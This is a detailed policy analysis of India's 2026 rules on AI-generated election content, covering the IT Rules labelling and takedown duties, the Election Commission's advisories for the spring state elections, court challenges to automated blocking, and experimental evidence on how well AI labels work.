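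Translation is harder still to classify. The exemption clearly covers subtitles, but an AI tool that translates a Hindi speech into Tamil in the speaker's own voice generates new audio. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, gives voice cloning as an example of synthetically generated information, but lists translation among the things that do not count as such. The ministry says the answers are not a legal document, so a platform that relied on them would be taking some risk.

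### The label, the identifier and the user's declaration

Synthetically generated information that the Rules do not ban must carry a prominent label, which is a visible notice on images and video and a spoken disclosure at the start of audio. The ministry's draft of October 2025 had contained the 10 per cent minimum that the Commission copied into its advisory. The final text drops this minimum, which by February remained only in the Commission's advisory. Platforms may choose the label's size and format as long as users can immediately identify the content as synthetic.

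The difference between the IT Rules and the Commission's advisory makes enforcement harder. A platform can satisfy the Rules with a small but noticeable tag, while the party that posted the clip remains in breach of the advisory, which requires a label covering 10 per cent of the video. The Rules do not require the platform to check for the larger label, and the Commission cannot cite them against the party for failing to use it. Officials can measure whether a label meets the 10 per cent requirement, but there is no statutory penalty for breaching it. A platform that breaches the Rules may lose safe harbour, but whether a label is "prominent" is much easier to dispute than a percentage. The ministry may have been right to drop such an awkward figure, but it could still have set a minimum size for lettering or a minimum time for a label to stay on the screen.

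Platforms must also embed permanent metadata or a unique identifier in the file where this is technically feasible. The identifier must point to the service that made or modified the content, so it does not show which party ordered a clip. The Commission, by contrast, requires parties to disclose the name of the entity responsible. The Rules bar platforms from letting users remove or hide the label or identifier. MeitY gives "export without metadata" as an example of a prohibited option.

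These duties fall on intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit electronic records for others. The draft applied only to intermediaries whose tools create or alter synthetic content. The final text also covers those that only help people publish or share it, which Nishith Desai Associates think could include messaging and cloud storage services. But a consultancy that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is not acting as an intermediary, and it can produce a clip with no label or identifier. The platform then has to recognise the clip when someone uploads it.

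The Rules impose extra duties on significant social media intermediaries, platforms with more than five million registered users in India. Before a post goes live, the platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetically generated. It must then verify the answer with automated tools or other suitable measures, taking into account the "nature, format and source" of the material. If either the user's answer or the platform's check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform adds a label.

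An honest party will declare that its video is AI-generated, and the video will get a label even if the party's designers forgot to add one. A party that wants to pass off a fabricated recording as a leak will declare that it is not AI-generated. The declaration therefore helps mainly with the least important material, and labelling the rest depends on the platform's own check. A false declaration may break the platform's terms and lead it to suspend the user's account, though few platforms would want to suspend a governing party's official account during an election.

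A large platform is deemed to have failed in its duty if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaches the Rules, so missing a fake does not always put its safe harbour at risk. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the amendment sets no threshold for knowledge and leaves unclear whether an innocent failure to detect a fake counts. They expect cautious companies to label too much, which would teach users to ignore the labels. That prediction is reasonable, because a platform loses little by labelling a genuine video.

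### Banned content and the three-hour limit

Some synthetic content is unlawful even when labelled, and services must use technical measures to stop users making or sharing it. This includes child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, other obscene content, forged documents, and material that helps people obtain or make weapons and explosives. The category most relevant to elections is content that falsely depicts a real person or event in a deceptive way. MeitY's examples are deepfakes of people making statements they never made, and fabricated recordings of riots, attacks or "election violence".

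Read literally, the first example would cover the 2024 messages that used candidates' own cloned voices. The better reading is that the ban applies only to deception, so it allows a clone that is clearly labelled and made with the person's consent. It is less clear whether the ban allows a labelled deepfake of a rival taking a bribe. Its makers would say that the label removes the deception, and the rival would reply that many people will see a copy with the label cropped out.

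Services that help people create or share synthetic content must also warn them that misuse may be punishable under several laws, including, according to SCC Online, the Representation of the People Act. The warning requirement adds no election offence to that Act, so the gaps in its older provisions remain.

The amendment's sharpest change was to cut the time a platform has to remove content from 36 hours to three, starting when it receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised government officer. The officer must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general (a senior police rank) or the equivalent. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), a newspaper explainer, makes clear that the limit applies to all unlawful content, not only AI material.

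A platform's three hours begin when it receives the notice. The time the post was already online, including while the Commission's officials handled a complaint, does not count. The starting point of the parties' own three-hour limit, which dates from May 2024, is less clear.

A candidate may have a quicker remedy. The amendment cut the time platforms have to act on an individual's complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation from 24 hours to two. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a guide on a government-backed reference site, lists impersonation and morphed content alongside nudity. If the guide is right, a politician whose face or voice appears in a deepfake can complain directly to the platform without first persuading an official. The amendment also cut the limit for other removal requests from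 72 hours to 36, and for general complaints from 15 days to seven.

### How platforms can find synthetic content

A platform can meet its duty to verify users' declarations only if it can recognise synthetic content. The available methods are provenance metadata, watermarks and classifiers, and each works only under certain conditions.

Provenance metadata is a record, attached to a file, of where the content came from and how it was changed afterwards. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* explains that it uses cryptography to encode the content's origin and editing history, and that a small "cr" mark shows users that the record exists. A participating AI tool signs the record when it creates an image, and a platform can then check the signature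 to detect tampering. The record is strong evidence, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a messaging app compresses the file. A missing record doesn't show whether an image is genuine, because most genuine photographs don't have one either.

A watermark is a pattern that the AI tool embeds in the picture or sound, too faint for people to notice. It can survive a screenshot or compression that would destroy metadata, though heavy editing may still damage it. The platform needs the right detector for each company's watermark, and IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, says checkers currently have to try each system in turn. The European Union's code of practice of June 2026 gives AI companies until 2 February 2027 to introduce a common way of directing these checks. IPTC also says no existing technique is at once effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as the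 EU's AI Act requires. Anyone who runs an open model can also leave the watermark out.

When a file has neither metadata nor a watermark, the platform has to rely on a classifier, a program trained to spot statistical traces that AI tools leave. Classifiers can fail when a new tool leaves different traces or when compression blurs the old ones. Raina's unit found in 2024 that music or noise behind a synthetic voice can also defeat them. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU's code leaves this kind of detection optional because it is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, states that no technology can reliably show whether an image or video without metadata or a watermark is real.

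Even a fairly accurate classifier would wrongly flag many genuine clips, because few uploads are synthetic. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of synthetic clips and 95 per cent of genuine ones, and 1 per cent of uploads are synthetic, about the share that researchers found among viral WhatsApp messages in Uttar Pradesh in 2024. Of 10,000 uploads, it would flag 95 of the 100 synthetic clips and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong. The share of synthetic uploads has surely risen since 2024, but even at 10 per cent, nearly a third of the flags would be wrong.

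Wrongly labelling a genuine clip can do harm in an election. One of Jadoun's prospective clients in 2024 wanted voters to believe that an authentic, damaging video was fake, and a platform's mistaken "AI-generated" label would have achieved that for free. The Rules require reasonable and proportionate measures but set no maximum error rate. The government has introduced its own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's news agency report *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), but platforms must still check each post themselves before it goes live.

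### Speed against judgment

Officials defended the three-hour limit by telling Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, that the old 36-hour limit was too slow for false content that had gone viral. They are clearly right about elections. The BJP's Maharashtra clips of November 2024 appeared at about 11 pm the night before the vote. A platform that received a government notice at midnight could have left them up until noon on the day after polling, but the new limit would have required it to remove them by 3 am.

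Someone must decide within those three hours whether the content is unlawful. Nishith Desai Associates warn that companies with so little time to assess a request may remove too much. Singh adds that users have little chance to challenge an order before their posts disappear. The amendment provides that a platform does not lose safe harbour by removing content in compliance with the Rules, but it may lose it by leaving unlawful content up. A company concerned mainly with its own legal risk will therefore comply before examining the notice carefully.

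It also matters which official issues the notice. In 2024, police in several states pursued people who had shared altered videos of the politicians those forces answered to. A deputy inspector general is more senior than the officers who usually open such cases, but still belongs to a force that a state government controls. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, contrasts these notices with the older blocking power in section 69A of the Information Technology Act. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 2015 because it was limited to narrow grounds and came with safeguards, including written reasons and a hearing for affected speakers. The three-hour procedure now requires written reasons, but the speaker gets no hearing before the post comes down.

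The ministry could have tested these objections in a consultation. It invited comments on its October 2025 draft, and several of the changes that followed, such as the exclusion of text, were sensible. But that draft was about labelling and traceability. Fox Mandal's *AI Content* (2026) notes that the final version differed substantially from the draft and put much more stress on speed. The public could not comment on the three-hour rule before the ministry notified it, and industry bodies had to ask for a consultation afterwards.

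The ministry applied the same three-hour limit to every kind of unlawful content all year round. That limit is easy to defend for a fabricated recording during the silence period, but harder to defend for a satirical video six months before an election, when a day's delay would give a lawyer time to look at the notice and the user time to answer it. A limit that varied with the circumstances would have met much of the government's concern.

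### Proposals after February

On 21 April, while the spring campaigns were still under way, the ministry proposed to replace the requirement of "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label for the whole length of the content. ThePrint reports that the ministry added this proposal to draft amendments it had published on 30 March, and extended the comment period to 7 May. The change would stop platforms from showing a label briefly and then removing it. The proposal does not specify the label's size, however, while the Commission's advisory specifies a size but no duration.

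Another proposal would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk legal action. An official said in August that the ministry might notify this rule separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The rule would give the ministry's advisories to platforms a legal force that the Commission's advisories to parties have never had. It would also let the ministry add duties without amending the Rules, which makes the lack of consultation in February more worrying.

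In September the government went further and questioned whether Meta is an intermediary for the advertisements on its Facebook and Instagram platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026). Safe harbour protects only intermediaries. If Meta were found not to be one for advertisements, it could be liable for an unlawful political advertisement much as a newspaper is, though ordinary posts on party accounts would not be affected.

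### Automated blocking and the court cases

The amendment's change to Rule 4(4) caused the most trouble in 2026, though it had little to do with AI. The rule had previously required large platforms only to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain content. The ministry made this mandatory, and platforms must now find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed after a court order or government notice. Vengattil and Kalra (2026), in *What is Modi's automated takedown law*, explain that a single order now triggers an automated search for copies.

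The idea is attractive for election fakes because hundreds of accounts may post the same clip and no official could send a notice about each one. Sinha reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, more than 130 times the 41,357 it restricted in the previous six months. The rule was in force for only about four months of that half-year. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not to a larger number of formal orders. The total covers every kind of unlawful content, so it does not show how many items were deepfakes or campaign posts.

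Government agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms between March and July, and 82 per cent of them came from state authorities. Even if all of them had gone to Meta, the company would have restricted roughly 18 items for each address. The ratio is only a rough guide because the periods do not match exactly, but it shows that an error in one notice can now spread to many items.

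Users began to complain in the autumn. Instagram restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a well-known political cartoonist, from September to October. In late October it took down two reels by the legal news site LiveLaw about proceedings in the Supreme Court. LiveLaw petitioned the Delhi High Court to have the reels restored and challenged the constitutionality of Rule 4(4). LiveLaw (2026) reported that the court issued notice on 19 November, calling on the other side to respond.

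The youth wing of Congress brought a second case on 25 November against Meta and two ministries. The petitioners list harmless posts that Meta had made unavailable in India since 29 September, including birthday greetings and wedding invitations, and argue that the posts had only Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph in common. Meta later reinstated some of them. A filter may have matched a photograph from a post that Meta had previously removed. That would fit the company's insistence that it blocks only identical copies, and would show how such a filter can block a harmless post that reuses a picture. It would not explain any post that the filter caught by name alone. The petitioners suspect political suppression, but the cartoonist's and LiveLaw's experiences suggest that the filter's errors were not confined to one party.

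Both petitions challenge automated blocking. If the judges strike down Rule 4(4), platforms will still have to label synthetic content and obey notices within three hours, but officials will have to identify each copy of a fake themselves. Meta opposed the Congress petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

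## The rules announced for the five state elections in March 2026

The three-hour limit on platforms was less than three weeks old when the Commission called senior officials of the large social media companies to its New Delhi headquarters for a meeting on 11 March. Meta and others in the industry had already objected to the limit. According to *Election Commission to meet social media platforms on 11 March*, published beforehand by the trade site Indian Television, the Commission wanted better monitoring of content, quicker responses to complaints during campaigns, and a framework for the "optimal and responsible" use of social media within existing law. The social media passage of the Commission's election announcement four days later did not mention any framework from the meeting and relied on the platforms' 2019 Voluntary Code of Ethics.

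### The announcement of 15 March

Gyanesh Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, announced the schedule at a press briefing. Assam, Kerala and Puducherry would vote on 9 April and Tamil Nadu on 23 April. West Bengal would vote in two phases, down from eight at its previous Assembly election, with 152 seats on 23 April and 142 on 29 April. Officials would count the votes on 4 May. The Model Code covered 25 days of campaigning before the vote in Kerala and 39 in Tamil Nadu. Having fewer phases in West Bengal also reduced an old difficulty, that parties could still campaign in one part of the state while another was in its silence period. This would now happen only between 21 and 23 April.

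At the briefing, a reporter from the news agency IANS asked about misinformation and deepfakes. Telangana Today's *EC warns against AI deepfakes while announcing Assembly poll dates* (2026) reports the Chief Election Commissioner's reply that "our nodal officers in every state will monitor such cases" and that they would have content taken down or file FIRs where necessary. The Commissioner spoke about catching deceptive material and did not mention labels.

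The Election Commission of India included three sentences on AI in that day's press note, within a long passage on the media. It recalled that it "has advised the parties against misuse of AI based tools" to make deepfakes that distort information or spread misinformation, which refers to earlier advice and adds no new prohibition. Parties, their leaders, candidates and star campaigners "shall take necessary measures for prominent labeling" of synthetic content that they share on social media for campaigning, using one of the notations suggested in 2025, such as "AI-Generated". Advertisements and promotional material "must carry appropriate disclaimers wherever synthetic content is used".

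All of this comes almost word for word from the advisory of January 2025. The March passage, part of an 82-page press note, omits the details that the Commission added on 24 October 2025: a minimum label size of 10 per cent, the label's position on the screen, a named source, internal records and takedown within three hours.

The October requirements, including the 10 per cent measure, still applied in all five elections, although the announcement did not say so directly. Earlier in the same passage, the Commission extended the "related instructions of the Commission issued from time to time" to online posts, and the October advisory was to stay in force until further orders. But a party official who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that a line of small text was enough.

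Parties in Puducherry learned even less from their local officials. *General Elections to the Puducherry Legislative Assembly, 2026* (Chief Electoral Officer, Puducherry, 2026), a nine-page press note of the same day, does not mention AI or labels. The closest it comes is "Meiporul 2.0", an expanded version of a 2024 public campaign, which asks people to "pause, verify, and proceed" before they believe or share a forwarded message about the election. The campaign directs people to the official websites and accounts of the Commission and the local elections department, where voters can check a polling date but not whether a politician really spoke the words in a clip. The office also promised a round-the-clock social media monitoring cell.

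### The Tamil Nadu release

Archana Patnaik, Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer, supplied most of the missing details on 20 March. ThePrint's *Misleading, unlawful AI-generated political ads will be taken down* (2026), a PTI news agency report, quotes her release: "All AI-generated or digitally altered content must carry a clear and prominent label". The label must cover at least 10 per cent of the display area, or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. Parties must also clearly disclose the creator or the entity responsible. Patnaik prohibited content that misrepresents a person's identity, voice or appearance without consent and is likely to mislead voters.

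The measure matches the October advisory, which Deccan Herald quotes. Elsewhere Patnaik's wording differs from the advisory and mostly improves on it. Patnaik dropped the troublesome word "unlawful" from the clause on likeness, which now covers any misleading clip that uses a person's likeness without their consent. The takedown clause, which was too broad in October, now covers only "misleading or unlawful" content.

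The phrase "digitally altered" is more doubtful. The October label applied to images, audio and video that were "synthetically generated or AI-altered". Read literally, Patnaik's phrase also covers material edited without AI, which would usefully bring in conventional edits such as the Amit Shah clip of 2024. But every campaign poster is digitally altered in some sense, and parties could hardly put a label covering a tenth of each one. Patnaik was urging parties to follow the Commission's existing guidelines, so the narrower October wording presumably prevails.

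PTI's account of the release does not mention that video labels must go at the top of the screen or that parties must keep records of their AI material. It also does not specify where the creator's name should appear. The October advisory accepts a name in the metadata, so "clearly disclosed" might be a stricter requirement.

Patnaik's best-known sentence was that misleading or unlawful content on party accounts "shall be taken down within three hours of detection or reporting". It doesn't specify who must remove the content. Patnaik was much more likely to be repeating the parties' own duty than promising that officials would do it. That duty dates from May 2024, and the Commission had restated it in October in nearly the same words. A promise that officials would remove content would have been new and bold, because a chief electoral officer has no means of deleting a party's post. If Patnaik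 was repeating the parties' duty, the release gave parties in Tamil Nadu little information beyond the October advisory, but it was still useful because it put the rules in one short text at the start of the campaign.

### Three limits of three hours

By the middle of the campaign, three duties had the same deadline. The Election Commission of India published the newest in *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), a press note of 19 April on unlawful social media content.

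| Who must act | When the three hours start | What content |
|---|---|---|
| A party, on its own account | When someone detects or reports the content | Misleading or unlawful synthetic content |
| A platform, under the IT Rules | When it receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer | Any unlawful content, with or without AI |
| A platform, under the Commission's direction | When someone brings the content to its notice | Misleading or unlawful content that is AI-generated or manipulated |

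News reports confused the duties of parties with those of platforms. The headline of Babushahi's *Political Parties to remove fake content on social media platforms* (2026), an ANI news agency report on the Commission's 19 April press note, gives parties three hours to remove fake content after it comes to their notice. The May 2024 advisory set that duty for parties. In the April note, the three-hour limit applies to content brought to the platforms' notice, and the Commission asks parties to label AI-generated material and disclose its source.

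The confusion matters because the duties have very different consequences. A party that ignores its own deadline risks a notice or censure from the Commission. A platform that ignores an officer's notice may lose safe harbour, so it has a strong commercial reason to comply. The Commission stated no consequence for a platform that misses the deadline in its direction of 19 April, and it is not clear that there is one. An email from a rival party's lawyer about a deepfake surely brings it to the platform's notice in the ordinary sense, but the email is not an order. The platform could therefore wait for an officer's notice and keep its safe harbour, at least as far as this deadline is concerned.

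The direction is also vague about what the platform has to do. Content "shall be acted upon" within three hours, and later in the note the Commission counts clarifications and rebuttals, as well as removals and FIRs, among the actions officials had taken. Perhaps a platform could comply by adding a label or a link to a correction. That would be better than removal for a satirical video, but it would not satisfy a party that has found a fake bribery tape of its candidate online.

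The Commission wrote that it "had" given this direction but did not say when. The press note appeared ten days after voters in Assam, Kerala and Puducherry went to the polls and two days before the silence period began in Tamil Nadu.

### When a video needs approval

If a recognised party in Tamil Nadu makes a 30-second video in which an AI-generated likeness of a rival leader laughs at a flooded street in Chennai, it must put a label across the top tenth of the picture and name whoever made the video. The party will argue that it does not need the leader's consent because nobody could be misled by a video with such a label. The next step depends on whether the party pays to show the video.

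If the video is an advertisement, the party needs a certificate from the state's Media Certification and Monitoring Committee. An individual candidate needs one from the district committee. Under the Tamil Nadu release, recognised parties and their candidates must apply at least three days before the broadcast, and everyone else at least seven. The committee processes applications within 48 hours. To run the video on 20 April, the last day before the silence period, a recognised party would have had to apply by 17 April and an unrecognised party by 13 April. The longer notice is hard to justify when the committee needs only two days, and it prevents an unrecognised party from answering an attack with a paid advertisement in the same week.

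A party that disagrees with the committee can appeal to a state-level Appellate Committee and then to the Commission. News On AIR's *EC issues order to regulate political advertisements across electronic & digital media* (2026), a report by India's public broadcaster, notes that the chief electoral officer heads the appellate body. In Tamil Nadu that was Patnaik, who had issued the instructions. A party refused on 19 April, with a slot booked for the 20th, would have needed a decision on its appeal before the slot the next day.

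The committee could properly refuse an advertisement that used AI without a disclaimer, because the 15 March press note requires one. Telling whether an advertisement used AI is harder, and a committee that cannot tell has to ask the party. Neither PTI nor News On AIR mentions a test for synthetic content or a declaration that the applicant must sign.

On 20 March, the day of Patnaik's release, the Commission ordered pre-certification of political advertisements for the five elections. Most of the order was routine, although Surender Kumar's *No political ads without approval* (2026), an article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, presented it as a tightening of the rules. The Commission's *Political Parties to get advertisements pre-certified by MCMC* (2025), a press note for Bihar, had already required pre-certification of advertisements on websites and social media, told candidates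 to declare their authentic accounts, and given parties the same 75 days after the election to report what they spent online. The Bihar note mentions only parties and candidates. The 2026 order also names organisations and individuals, but this may only spell out a duty that they already had.

The parties' spending reports must include the cost of developing content as well as payments to internet companies. But the Commission did not ask for AI work as a separate item, so the reports may not show how much a party paid for it. A party can report the studio that generated its videos together with its photographers and editors. The reports also come far too late for voters to use.

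Pre-certification applies to television, paid social media posts and, under the Commission's 15 March press note, bulk text and voice messages sent by phone. A candidate therefore needs approval even to call thousands of voters with a clone of their own voice. If the software inserts each voter's name, as it did in some WhatsApp greetings in 2024, the committee can approve only a sample. According to News On AIR (2026), print advertisements needed a certificate only if they were to appear on polling day or the day before. Earlier in the campaign, a party could print an AI-generated picture of a flooded street without showing it to a committee, though the picture would still have needed a label.

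If the party posts the video on its own account, no committee reviews it first. The Election Commission of India's 2024 training slides exempt such posts, and the exemption still seems to apply, although headlines suggested that all online campaigning needed approval. The March 2026 orders refer throughout to "political advertisements" and do not redefine the term. The slides do not cover a video that a party posts for free and later pays the platform to show to more people, so its status is unclear. It would be sensible to treat it as an advertisement once the party pays.

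### From a complaint to the platform

Suppose the party posts the video without a label at 9 pm on 20 April, and viewers take it for real. The rival leader's staff report it to the party at 10 pm, so the party itself has a duty to remove it by 1 am. If the party does nothing, someone has to approach the platform, but the Commission's published instructions give no single answer on who should do so.

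Under the 2024 procedure, a chief electoral officer's office had to go through the Commission's nodal officers in New Delhi. By March 2026 this had changed. In an answer on 15 March, the Chief Election Commissioner gave the task to nodal officers in each state. The Commission's training institute held courses for state police nodal officers from 10 to 16 March. On 19 March, according to Kumar, writing in Organiser, the Commission met the chief electoral officers, the states' police and IT nodal officers, and representatives of the platforms to go through the rules and ensure timely action against false information. Organiser sympathises with the governing party, but Kumar was summarising a Commission press note, so there is little reason to doubt that the meeting took place.

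The clearest evidence of the new route comes from a case in Kerala that did not involve AI. On 23 March the state's chief electoral officer's office admitted that, through a clerical error, it had sent political parties a 2019 document carrying the seal of the BJP's state unit. The next day the state's cyber police wrote directly to platforms, including X, demanding the removal of posts about the document by news outlets and public figures. South First's *Shooting the messenger* (2026) reproduces the notice, which cites section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act and rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, the provisions behind the three-hour limit. The police alleged that the posts insulted the Commission and threatened public order. According to Scroll's *Kerala Police orders social media platforms to remove posts carrying EC letter*, they also warned the platforms that leaving the posts up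 would make them liable for abetment.

South First was not a neutral observer, since the police wanted some of its posts removed, but the text of the notice is not in dispute. The police told the site that they acted on the Commission's directions. Rathan Kelkar, Kerala's chief electoral officer, said that the Commission had told the cyber police to act on misinformation and breaches of the Model Code, and that they had "the right to act". He also said that he did not know about this notice or why the police had issued it. Under the 2024 procedure, the complaint would have had to pass through his own office, where someone might have pointed out that the document was genuine and that the office had already admitted the mistake.

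The Commission's press note of 19 April confirms that the change applied in all five elections. It said that the "State IT Nodal Officers notified under IT act" were monitoring posts and acting on them, and it listed posts that breached the Model Code, threatened law and order, or spread false narratives about the voting process. State officers no longer had to wait for New Delhi, though the old channel may have survived, since the Voluntary Code still provided for a dedicated line between the Commission and the platforms.

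These officers get their power over platforms from the IT Rules, and a government can confer it by notification. For example, a notification of 2 June (Delhi Home Department, 2026) authorises the territory's senior home officials and names a joint commissioner of police as state nodal officer. Delhi did not vote that spring, and other governments may choose differently. During an election, the officers involved answer to the Commission, at least formally. According to Puducherry's press note, officials and police engaged in running an election count as being on deputation to the Commission until it is over. They could also send notices in large numbers through Sahyog, which The Wire describes as a portal that the home ministry introduced in October 2024 to automate removal notices from central and state authorities, including the police. Kerala's notice cites the same provisions as Sahyog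 notices, though this does not prove that the police sent it through the portal.

For the flooded-street video, the new route is much faster than the old one. Even so, if a nodal officer sees the complaint the next morning and sends a notice at 9 am, the platform has until noon to act. It can meet that legal deadline even though the video has been up for 15 hours. The leader in the video might do better to complain directly to the platform, since the IT Rules allow only two hours for complaints about impersonation.

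The notice also needs grounds beyond the missing label, because Rule 3(1)(d) deals with unlawful content and the 10 per cent requirement comes from an advisory, not a statute. An officer can argue that the video deceptively depicts a real person, which the IT Rules ban. The officer would have a much weaker case for removing an unlabelled AI video that the party had posted of its own leader visiting a temple. If that video looked real, the platform should have labelled it, but the remedy would be to add the label, not to remove the video. The fast route therefore helps against deceptive fakes but does little to make parties label their other AI videos.

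### Accounts outside the rules

The labelling duty of 15 March applies to "all Political Parties", their leaders, candidates and star campaigners. The Commission had addressed its October advisory only to recognised parties and their representatives. An unrecognised party therefore had to label its videos, but could argue that the Commission had not told it how large the label should be. Patnaik's release removed most of that doubt in Tamil Nadu because it was addressed to political parties and candidates in general.

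The parties' takedown duty is narrower because it covers only party accounts. A candidate who posts a misleading deepfake on a personal account breaks the labelling rule and probably the clause on likeness, but the three-hour deadline, as worded, does not apply. Candidates already declare their accounts to officials, so the Commission could easily have extended the deadline to those accounts.

As in October, neither duty covers ordinary users or unofficial supporter pages. For these, the Commission only asked parties and candidates to ensure that their supporters do not engage in hate speech and fake news, and the request does not mention labels. The labelling duty covers content "shared for campaigning", so it plainly applies if a party gives an unlabelled video to a friendly page and the party's own account then shares the post. The duty does not apply if supporters spread the video without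 the party's help, and proving that the party supplied it would take an investigation.

Platforms must still label realistic synthetic content posted by supporters, as by any other user, and police can pursue anyone whose post breaks the criminal law. In this respect the rules are harsher on ordinary people than on parties. A volunteer who forwards a fake may face an FIR, as several did in 2024, while a party that posts an unlabelled but lawful video risks only the Commission's sanctions.

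None of the orders of March 2026 attached a penalty to a missing label. The Commission mentioned penalties where it had them. In its 15 March press note, it reminded the media of the prison term for breaking the silence period. Puducherry's chief electoral officer threatened government employees who took part in politics with disciplinary action and prosecution under section 223 of the penal code, which punishes disobedience to a lawful order of a public servant. The Commission could perhaps try the same section against a party official who ignored the labelling instruction, but it announced no plan to do so, and a court would first have to accept that an advisory to parties is such an order. A simpler sanction was available for unlabelled advertisements, because a committee could withhold the certificate they needed. Ordinary posts on party accounts need no certificate, so the Commission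 could not use that sanction against them.

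## What experiments show about labels on AI content

Parties risked little by leaving the label off an ordinary post in spring 2026, so the rule relied mainly on their goodwill. Even full compliance would have helped voters only if labels work. A voter who sees "AI-Generated" on a clip may realise that it is synthetic, believe its claim less, find it less persuasive, or think worse of the party that posted it. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone may know that a video of a politician is fake and still like the politician less after watching it.

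Researchers test labels by showing the same material to randomly chosen groups, labelled for some and unlabelled for others. Most of this work comes from North America and Europe.

### Whether people notice the label

In *Human or AI?* (2025), Lockhart and Tessono tested two sizes of label on 2,472 residents of Canada in autumn 2024. A browser extension rebuilt each participant's Facebook feed and inserted two AI-generated posts. One group saw the posts without a label, a second saw a small disclaimer at the top of each, and a third saw a full-screen label that hid each post until they removed it.

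The small disclaimer made no significant difference to whether participants believed the posts or would share them. Among participants shown it, 39 per cent thought the labelling effective at showing that the content was AI-generated, the same share as among those shown no label. The full-screen label raised the figure to 60 per cent. It also reduced the audience, since only 43 per cent of that group remembered seeing one of the posts, against 67 per cent of the group without labels. But participants who looked behind the full-screen label found the posts as credible as everyone else did.

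The Commission's label must cover a tenth of the picture, which puts it between these two sizes. It is much harder to miss than a small disclaimer but leaves most of the picture visible. The Canadian results suggest that it would help more people recognise that a clip is synthetic but do little to change what they believe.

Position probably matters less than legibility. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gamage and colleagues tested ten label designs that varied in colour, position, detail and other features. All ten led participants to think that the content was AI-generated or edited, although participants trusted some designs more than others. In interviews by another team, visually impaired people struggled to use visual signs of AI content. The Commission's on-screen label would not help such voters.

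### Whether people believe the claim

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments on belief, used real cases of misinformation. In October 2023, 3,223 Americans each saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. An "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small shift that would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 44th percentile. The label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share the post. It was a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first, so a bigger label might work somewhat better.

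Höltervennhoff's team found a similarly modest benefit among 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged 24 posts, and the treatment groups saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of images. The probability that participants rejected a false claim shown with an AI-generated image was 82.1 per cent without the label and 84.9 per cent with it. Participants already doubted most of the false posts, so the label could add little. It might help more with a fake that most people would otherwise believe.

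The researchers also included true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and participants believed these less when the images were labelled. People seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false, although it meant only that the image was AI-generated. Altay and Gilardi found the same effect with news headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. Readers doubted labelled headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story.

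This matters in India because much of the parties' synthetic content is honest. Daepp and colleagues use the term "auth fakes" for serious AI portrayals that the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language. Some voters who saw the Commission's label on such a speech would doubt that the politician had made its promises, even though the politician had.

### The Commission's three notations

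The Commission accepts any of three labels, "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". The best evidence on how people understand such terms comes from a 2023 survey by Ziv Epstein and colleagues of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each participant received one of nine terms and decided whether it applied to each of 20 types of content. According to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, people linked "AI generated" closely with content made using AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it. They did not link "synthetic" or "edited" closely with either kind of content.

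"Synthetic Content" is therefore a poor label, at least in the languages of the survey, because it is a specialist term that many voters will not understand.

Epstein's team did not test "Digitally Enhanced". The nearest equivalent is "edited or digitally altered", a label in Wittenberg's second experiment, which involved 4,356 Americans in December 2023. Participants rated it 0.30 standard deviations less helpful than the AI label for understanding how the content was made. It still reduced belief by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. "Enhanced" is probably weaker than "altered" because it suggests an improvement to a real picture. A voter who saw that label on a wholly invented scene could reasonably think the scene was real and only the lighting had been improved.

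None of the three phrases states that the scene never happened. "AI-Generated" comes closest, but only because viewers guess that AI content is false, which also makes them doubt true claims. More direct wording works better against misinformation. In Wittenberg's first experiment, a "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". In the second, a label that mentioned AI and added that the image "could mislead people" lowered it by 0.34.

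A party is unlikely to say that its own video could mislead people, and an independent body would need time to judge this. The Commission could instead require realistic scenes to carry a plain statement of fact, such as "Made with AI. This did not happen." The label would not stop a party determined to deceive, but it would help voters who see an honestly labelled video and do not know what "synthetic" means. A dubbed speech would need different words, since the speech did happen.

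### Persuasion by a video that viewers know is fake

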